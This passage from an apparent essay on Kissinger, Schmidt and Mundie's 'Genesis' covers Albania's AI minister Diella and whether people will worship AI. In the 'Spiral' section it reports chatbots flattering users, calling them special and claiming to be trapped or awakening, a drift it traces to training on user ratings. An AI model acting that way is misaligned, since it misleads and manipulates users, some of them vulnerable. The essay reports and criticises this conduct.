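*Genesis* presents most of its remedies in chapter 8, "Strategy". It calls for a definition of human dignity, arguing that without one nobody could tell whether an AI might one day deserve similar respect or "stand fully in place of a human". Ralph Losey, the lawyer who reviewed the book for EDRM, connects this to Kant's principle that people must never treat one another merely as means. He also notes that Kissinger, as a 21-year-old American soldier, helped liberate the Ahlem concentration camp near Hanover and wrote that the prisoners "barely looked human".

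A shared definition of dignity could rule out some things, such as a system that sacrifices a minority because the total benefit is greater. But it would not settle who governs, because ministers could be certain that an AI had no dignity and still do everything it recommended.

The next remedy is that humans should "retain and exercise the power of conscious choice". This goal is hard to dispute, but it doesn't address the problem that the Moctezuma story is supposed to illustrate. People can lose power through a series of sensible decisions, even if they make each one consciously. On Townsend's account, Moctezuma thought carefully throughout. The ability to take a decision back would help more. That requires a legal power to switch the AI off or overrule it, and officials who can still do the work without it, just as a hospital can take away a surgeon's right to operate because it has other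 surgeons.

The third proposal in *Genesis* answers a question that Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie think must define human strategy: "Will we become more like them, or will they become more like us?" They consider implants and changes to human DNA but call extreme self-redesign generally undesirable, and conclude that people should make AI more like themselves by building an understanding of human nature into it. This may well reduce the risk that an AI pursues something monstrous. But the machine mediator was attractive because it lacked a human trait, self-interest. Presumably the aim is for AI to share only people's better qualities. Somebody would have to select those qualities, which again raises Schmidt's question about who writes the constitution.

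### Albania's AI minister

Albania has since put an AI system in its cabinet, at least in name. On 11 September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella as minister of state for artificial intelligence, to oversee public procurement. Diella is a digital avatar of a woman in traditional dress, according to the EU Institute for Security Studies, which reported the appointment (EUISS (2025)). Rama promised that public tenders would become "100% incorruptible". He argued, as *Genesis* does for an AI mediator, that people distrust self-interested officials and so should welcome a machine that has no interests.

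Diella's legal position is much weaker than the title of minister suggests. Albania's constitution requires ministers to be mentally competent citizens over 18, so observers regard the appointment as symbolic, according to Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister*. The Tirana Times reported that the president's decree made Rama directly responsible for Diella. Semini (2025), in *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament*, reported that the avatar's speech to parliament a week after its unveiling included the defence that the constitution "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood".

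Diella began in January 2025 as an assistant that helped people find documents on the government's website. *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) reports that more than a year later it was technically still a chatbot, and that there was no public evidence that it made decisions by itself. Anila Bisha, the actor who lent the avatar her face and voice, is suing for €1 million because she says she agreed to appear as a website assistant, not a minister.

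In December 2025 a court ordered measures including house arrest against senior officials of the state agency that runs Diella, in an investigation into alleged corruption. *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (ABC Color, 2026) reported that the agency was still under investigation over alleged bid-rigging when Diella completed its first year in office. Even with a chatbot as minister, people can still try to bribe those who run it or award its contracts.

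So far, Albania's case is almost the reverse of the book's Aztec story, in which the strangers ruled through a captive emperor. The machine is the figurehead, and a human politician holds the power. The more immediate risk is that officials will present their own choices as the decisions of an incorruptible machine.

Diella's role may soon grow. In November 2026 the government presented a new system of centralized procurement, and Kokonozi (2026) reported in *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* that a second virtual assistant, Gjoni, would join Diella. Rama said that work on the electronic system was ready to start. According to the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Diella is to draw on more than 40 public registers and supervise technical specifications, price ceilings and the evaluation of bids, while humans keep the final decision. Human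 control will mean little if automation bias leads officials to approve whatever Diella recommends. A public record of how often they overrule it, and why, would show whether they are really making the decisions.

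## Whether people will worship AI

Officials who approve whatever Diella recommends would be deferring to a machine, and perhaps letting it rule, but not worshipping it. Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher raised the possibility of worship in one sentence of their 2023 Wall Street Journal essay, writing that the arrival of "an unknowable and apparently omniscient instrument" able to alter reality "may trigger a resurgence in mystic religiosity".

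They did not explain what form the resurgence would take. Earlier, the essay says that ChatGPT's speed and range encourage "unquestioning acceptance" and "a kind of magical atmosphere", which suggests reverence for the machine itself. But a resurgence is the return of something older, and people who find the world baffling might go back to astrology or church without revering a machine. The essay next discusses mass obedience to 20th-century ideologies, so they were probably more worried about obedience than about worship.

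Religion Watch's *AI as a dehumanizing or desecularizing force?* (2023) describes other writers of that year who drew opposite conclusions about AI and religion. The historian Yuval Noah Harari wondered what would happen to history once AI began producing its own religions. Leibel Leibovitz, writing in the religious magazine First Things, expected machines to outperform lawyers and doctors, leaving people no choice but to learn "how to be soulful". He too was predicting a religious revival, but one that doesn't require anyone to revere AI.

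Gizmodo's *Henry Kissinger, the Man Who Nearly Started WWIII, Is Making Bonkers Predictions* was more dismissive, calling the three men "The AI Stooges" and pointing out that ChatGPT could not do elementary arithmetic. That criticism is now dated, and it was beside the point, because people did not consult the oracle at Delphi for arithmetic. Gizmodo's better objection was that Schmidt, who reportedly had investments in military AI startups, stood to gain from a panic about AI. By December 2026, the question of whether people will worship AI seemed less eccentric, and Drachman (2026), in *Is AI Becoming the World's New Religion?*, put it to Johan Eddebo, a scholar of religion.

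### Worship or war

Schmidt was already asking a version of this question before ChatGPT existed. At the Council on Foreign Relations' *Malcolm and Carolyn Wiener Annual Lecture on Science and Technology* (2021), he imagined a computer that solves the puzzle of dark matter by a method no human can follow. He said people might rebel, reject the machine, fight it or "invent a religion for it", and he didn't think anyone knew which. Kissinger said at the same event that people might interpret the new picture of reality in a religious or mystical way, "or in some other manner".

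By February 2025, Schmidt had narrowed his range of outcomes. Michigan Public reported that Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie were particularly concerned that people might worship the new intelligence and "develop it into a religion", or that "they'll fight a war against it".

In December 2025 Schmidt told an audience at Harvard that the choice between religion and arms came from Kissinger, and that he himself had hoped for the religion, "because of course I benefit from the new religion, I guess", according to The Sociable's *‘I hope AI becomes a new religion because I benefit’* (2025). This sounds like a joke, but the headline leaves out "I guess" and so reads as a plain wish. The Sociable also reports Schmidt as saying that Kissinger made the remark 20 years earlier. That date is hard to believe for a remark about AI, because Kissinger told the Council on Foreign Relations that he had been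 "totally ignorant" of the field, and had not known Schmidt well, when Schmidt persuaded him to attend the lecture that started his interest.

Schmidt may have been joking, but he was right about who would benefit. Greg Epstein, the humanist chaplain at Harvard, warned in Harvard Gazette's *It may be neither higher nor intelligence* against projecting "divine goodness" onto a huge economic force aimed at selling more products. A company that owned an AI people worshipped could also rewrite it overnight, which no priesthood has been able to do with its god.

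People usually get used to things they don't understand, a response that the choice between worship and war leaves out. Few airline passengers could explain how a wing produces lift, but they don't worship the aircraft or attack it. People can also worship something and fight it. In the book's version of the conquest of Mexico, the Aztecs took the Spaniards for gods, and they also went to war with them.

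### A religion on request

Schmidt also tells a story about how Kissinger came to grasp the power of AI. The Nixon Foundation's *Building a Roadmap for Navigating AI* (2025) reports that Schmidt spoke at the Nixon Library on 4 March 2025 about writing two books with Kissinger. According to Ralph Losey, who summarized the recording for EDRM, Kissinger asked to try Anthropic's latest models, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, invited him to think of a prompt. Kissinger chose "Design a new religion that will spread rapidly in today's age", and the detailed reply, which included a plan of action, astonished him. In Losey's paraphrase, Schmidt said that this was when Kissinger first fully understood the AI revolution.

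That is probably too simple. In 2018, years before Anthropic existed, Kissinger had already announced the end of the Enlightenment, and he had since co-written a book on AI. Still, reading about a technology is different from watching it do something one has always thought of as human.

The prompt also reflected Kissinger's interests as a statesman. He asked the model for a doctrine that would spread, not whether God exists or whether the model was a god. This tested whether a machine could plan a campaign of mass persuasion. A religion that an AI designed could have a wholly traditional god, and its members might never learn that an AI wrote their scriptures.

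Losey gave the same prompt to OpenAI's o3 Pro in June 2025. The model took thirteen minutes to produce an eleven-point plan for a faith named "Synterra Path", which Losey found frighteningly well thought out. But persuading people to join a religion has always been harder than writing a plan for one. Joseph Smith and Muhammad had to persuade people who knew them, and their early followers risked their lives by joining.

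### Faiths that outlast states

The most detailed passage about religion in the book and related writing is in the Foreign Affairs essay, which overlaps with the book's chapter on security. The passage is about people who use AI and doesn't discuss worshipping it. Kissinger and colleagues imagine that uncontrolled open-source release gives small groups AI systems good enough to administer, provide for and defend themselves without a state. Some of these groups might have "a religious dimension". They write that Christianity, Islam and Hinduism have all been larger and longer-lasting than any state, so denomination might come to matter more than citizenship. The groups would compete for the loyalty of users online, as earlier powers competed for land.

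Ferguson's foreword to the Czech edition of "Genesis" lists the religious outcome and the open-source tribes as separate scenarios, while the essay combines them. In both, religion competes with the state as a way of organizing people.

The historical claim is only roughly right. There are about 1.2 billion Hindus, while India and China each have about 1.4 billion people. The Roman state, counted from Augustus to the fall of Constantinople in 1453, lasted longer than Islam has so far. The bigger problem is that religions have seldom acted as single political units. Christianity outlived every government in the Thirty Years' War, but Christians fought on both sides, and Catholic France under Cardinal Richelieu paid Protestant Sweden to fight the Catholic Habsburgs. Kissinger himself told this story at length in *Diplomacy* (1994).

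AI might change this if it gave a church the practical means that only states now have, such as schooling, welfare payments or defence against cyberattack. Churches have so far used AI much more modestly. tportal's *Što se dogodi kada umjetna inteligencija počne govoriti u ime Boga* (2026) describes "Apostle Stephen", a chatbot from the Redeemed Christian Church of God, a Pentecostal church that began in Nigeria and has nearly nine million members. In 2023 a large crowd in Bavaria attended a Protestant service mostly written by ChatGPT and delivered by four avatars on a screen. The Harvard Gazette reported that some found it inauthentic and others saw a way to make services more accessible. In both cases the object of devotion was still the Christian God.

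### A church without services

Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who helped start Google's self-driving car project and later worked for Uber, made the best-known attempt to turn AI itself into an object of worship. He founded a church called Way of the Future, which became widely known through a 2017 article in Wired. He expected AI to become so much more intelligent than people that it could fairly be called a god, and he wanted people to prepare for the handover of control. The church never held regular services. TechCrunch reported in 2021 that Levandowski had closed it and given its roughly $175,000 in funds to the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund. In 2023 he told Bloomberg that he was reviving it and that a couple of thousand people were interested.

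Levandowski doesn't fit the book's explanation well. Kissinger and Schmidt expected people to make a religion of AI because they could not understand it, but Levandowski understood the technology much better than most people and was impressed by what he thought it would become.

Critics often accuse others in the industry of the same faith. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who advised Pope Leo XIV on his encyclical about AI, wrote of "a new priesthood" in Silicon Valley, in a passage reproduced in *Pope’s encyclical injects religion into AI debate* on the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World. The investor Bill Gurley said that Anthropic's staff seemed to think they were "midwifing a deity". These are mostly metaphors, and they are applied loosely. Benanti's priesthood includes both people who fear that AI will destroy humanity and people who expect it to save them. The blog adds AI's strongest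 opponents, as believers in a rival ideology. If "religion" covers everyone with strong views on AI, the word doesn't help identify the people who actually worship it.

### The Spiral

Clearer cases appeared in 2025 among ordinary users. Brinsa (2026), in *A Religion With No Church*, retells The Verge's report on "spiralism", the AI researcher Adele Lopez's name for a pattern in thousands of chatbot conversations. Users described contact with "the Spiral", a mystical force they connected with consciousness, hidden physics and rights for AI. They also felt a duty to spread the word, and some produced newsletters, websites, books or custom chatbots to do it.

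Chatbots can drift into mystical talk for fairly ordinary reasons. Developers train them partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly. When a user hints at a hidden meaning, the chatbot may therefore elaborate on it instead of questioning it. The model bases each reply on the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier mystical remarks, so a small drift can grow. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it made the chatbot too flattering. In the conversations Brinsa describes, chatbots told users they were special, that the machine was trapped or awakening, and that other people would not understand.

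The scale of spiralism is uncertain but seems small. One person can have hundreds of conversations, so thousands of conversations need not mean thousands of believers. Even thousands would be a small share of ChatGPT's users, who numbered about 800 million a week by late 2025. Many of the accounts that promoted the Spiral drew little or no response, and some adherents seemed to be writing for inclusion in the training data of future models. Spiralism had the same weakness as Kissinger's prompt, in that chatbots could produce unlimited doctrine but could not bring together a group of believers.

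Private cases are harder to count. Rolling Stone reported in May 2025 on people whose partners or relatives had come to believe that ChatGPT was revealing cosmic truths or had given them a sacred mission. That October, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. That would be more than half a million people, but the estimate does not show how many had religious delusions, or whether the chatbot contributed to the delusions.

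In many accounts, even these believers treat the chatbot as a channel for a sacred force or truth, so worship may be the wrong word for much of what happened. Similarly, the Greeks at Delphi honoured Apollo, not his priestess. Believing that the chatbot is itself a divine being goes further, but the reports seldom separate the two beliefs.

### Advice, faith and trust

Many more people take personal troubles to AI without considering it holy. Shipley (2026), in *The Guru in Your Pocket*, cites a Pew Research Center survey in which about one in ten American adults, and one in five of those under 30, reported using chatbots for emotional support or advice. Shipley, a scholar of new religious movements, says people increasingly consult AI about grief, suffering and the meaning of their lives, and asks whether a new kind of religious movement is beginning. Some use chatbots built for the purpose.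 ABC News' *Need spiritual guidance?* (2026) reported that gurus had joined the trend, and that more spiritual seekers were finding AI a nonjudgmental source of insight.

In *Why AI resembles a charismatic religious leader*, Shipley argues that AI can be a charismatic figure without a stage, a church or disciples. The argument has some merit, since the sociologist Max Weber defined charisma by what followers see in a leader, whatever the leader is really like. But without a church or disciples, it is hard to tell a religious movement from a widespread habit. For generations, for example, people have written to newspaper advice columnists about grief and marriage without being considered a sect.

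In a June 2025 Pew survey, 73% of Americans said that AI should play no part at all in advising people about their faith in God. People may do in private what they disapprove of in a survey, so this use of AI could still grow. But the result suggests that anyone who openly founded an AI church in the United States would meet a good deal of resistance.

In *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, Mustafa Karataş and Keisha Cutright (2023) reported eight experiments with about 2,500 people. They prompted some participants to think about God, then offered them recommendations from a person or an AI on matters ranging from food to dental treatment. People prompted to think about God were more willing to consider the AI's advice. Karataş and Cutright suggested that thinking about God makes people feel small and reminds them that humans make mistakes,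 which makes human advice somewhat less appealing.

They also tested an explanation much closer to Kissinger's, that people connect AI with God because both are mysterious, and found no support for it. The finding that religious thoughts encourage deference deserves some caution, because other experiments that remind people of God and measure a change in behaviour have often failed to replicate. Even if it holds, none of the participants was treating the AI as a god.

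*Exposure to robot preachers undermines religious commitment* (2023), by Joshua Conrad Jackson and colleagues, gives a reason to doubt that people will worship AI. The researchers studied visitors to a Buddhist temple in Kyoto where a robot named Mindar preached, and ran a randomized experiment at a Taoist temple in which some worshippers heard a robot and others a human. People found the robots less credible and came away less committed to their religion. An online experiment suggested this was partly because people did not think the robot had a mind, and so did not think it could believe what it preached.

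This is evidence against expecting a robot clergy, but it is weaker evidence about chatbots. Mindar recited a prepared sermon, whereas a current chatbot answers questions, can remember what a user confided last month and can talk about an inner life. If credibility depends on seeming to have a mind, chatbots have a large advantage over a scripted robot.

### Idols that answer

*Antiqua et Nova*, a January 2025 note from the Vatican's offices for doctrine and for culture, warned that people who turn to AI as a greater being might make it a substitute for God. It said AI could be more seductive than the idols of the Bible, which had mouths but could not speak. It also argued that people who worship AI would really be worshipping humanity, since humans build AI and train it on human work. The worshippers need not agree. A follower of the Spiral, for example, thinks that the voice comes from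 somewhere beyond humanity.

In the passage that ChatGPT Is Eating the World quotes, Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) warns against self-sufficiency rather than worship of AI. Leo compares the present to the Tower of Babel, "a project conceived without reference to God", and contrasts it with the rebuilding of Jerusalem's walls. The builders of Babel wanted to make a name for themselves, not to worship their tower, and Leo warns that such self-sufficiency sacrifices human dignity to efficiency. The warning applies to a company or government that thinks it can manage without God, or without anyone else, even if nobody prays to its machines.

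Peter Kirchschlaeger, an ethicist at the University of Lucerne, rejects the idea of a "techno-religion" built around an all-knowing superintelligence. According to the university's *Belief in the Sacred Super AI* (2026), he argues that AI lacks essential elements of a religion, above all the possibility of a personal relationship with the divine.

This is a rather narrow definition of religion. It suits Christianity, but some forms of Buddhism do not centre on a relationship with a god, and Epicurus taught that the gods deserved reverence although they took no interest in human affairs. It is even weaker as a prediction, since Romans sacrificed to emperors who would never hear of them, and people have prayed to statues. If Kirchschlaeger is right that nobody divine is there to answer, worshipping AI would be a mistake, but many people could still make it.

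Matthew Ichihashi Potts, a minister and professor at Harvard, gave the Gazette a more practical reason for doubt. In his view, religion helps people live with suffering and death, which a more powerful AI will not end. He seems right about what religion is for, but people could still take their grief to a chatbot in the hope of the same help.

The desire for a personal relationship, which Kirchschlaeger says AI cannot give, may even lead people to worship AI. Many believers struggle with God's silence, whereas a chatbot replies within seconds, at any hour, and appears to care. The followers of the Spiral thought they had such a relationship. Opacity alone does not seem to make people worship a machine. Mathematicians have complained about AI-written proofs that they struggle to follow, and have spent a lot of time checking them, but no cult is known to have formed around the proofs. People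 are more likely to worship a machine that talks to them as if it had a mind and cared about them, and that depends heavily on how companies train their chatbots to speak about themselves.
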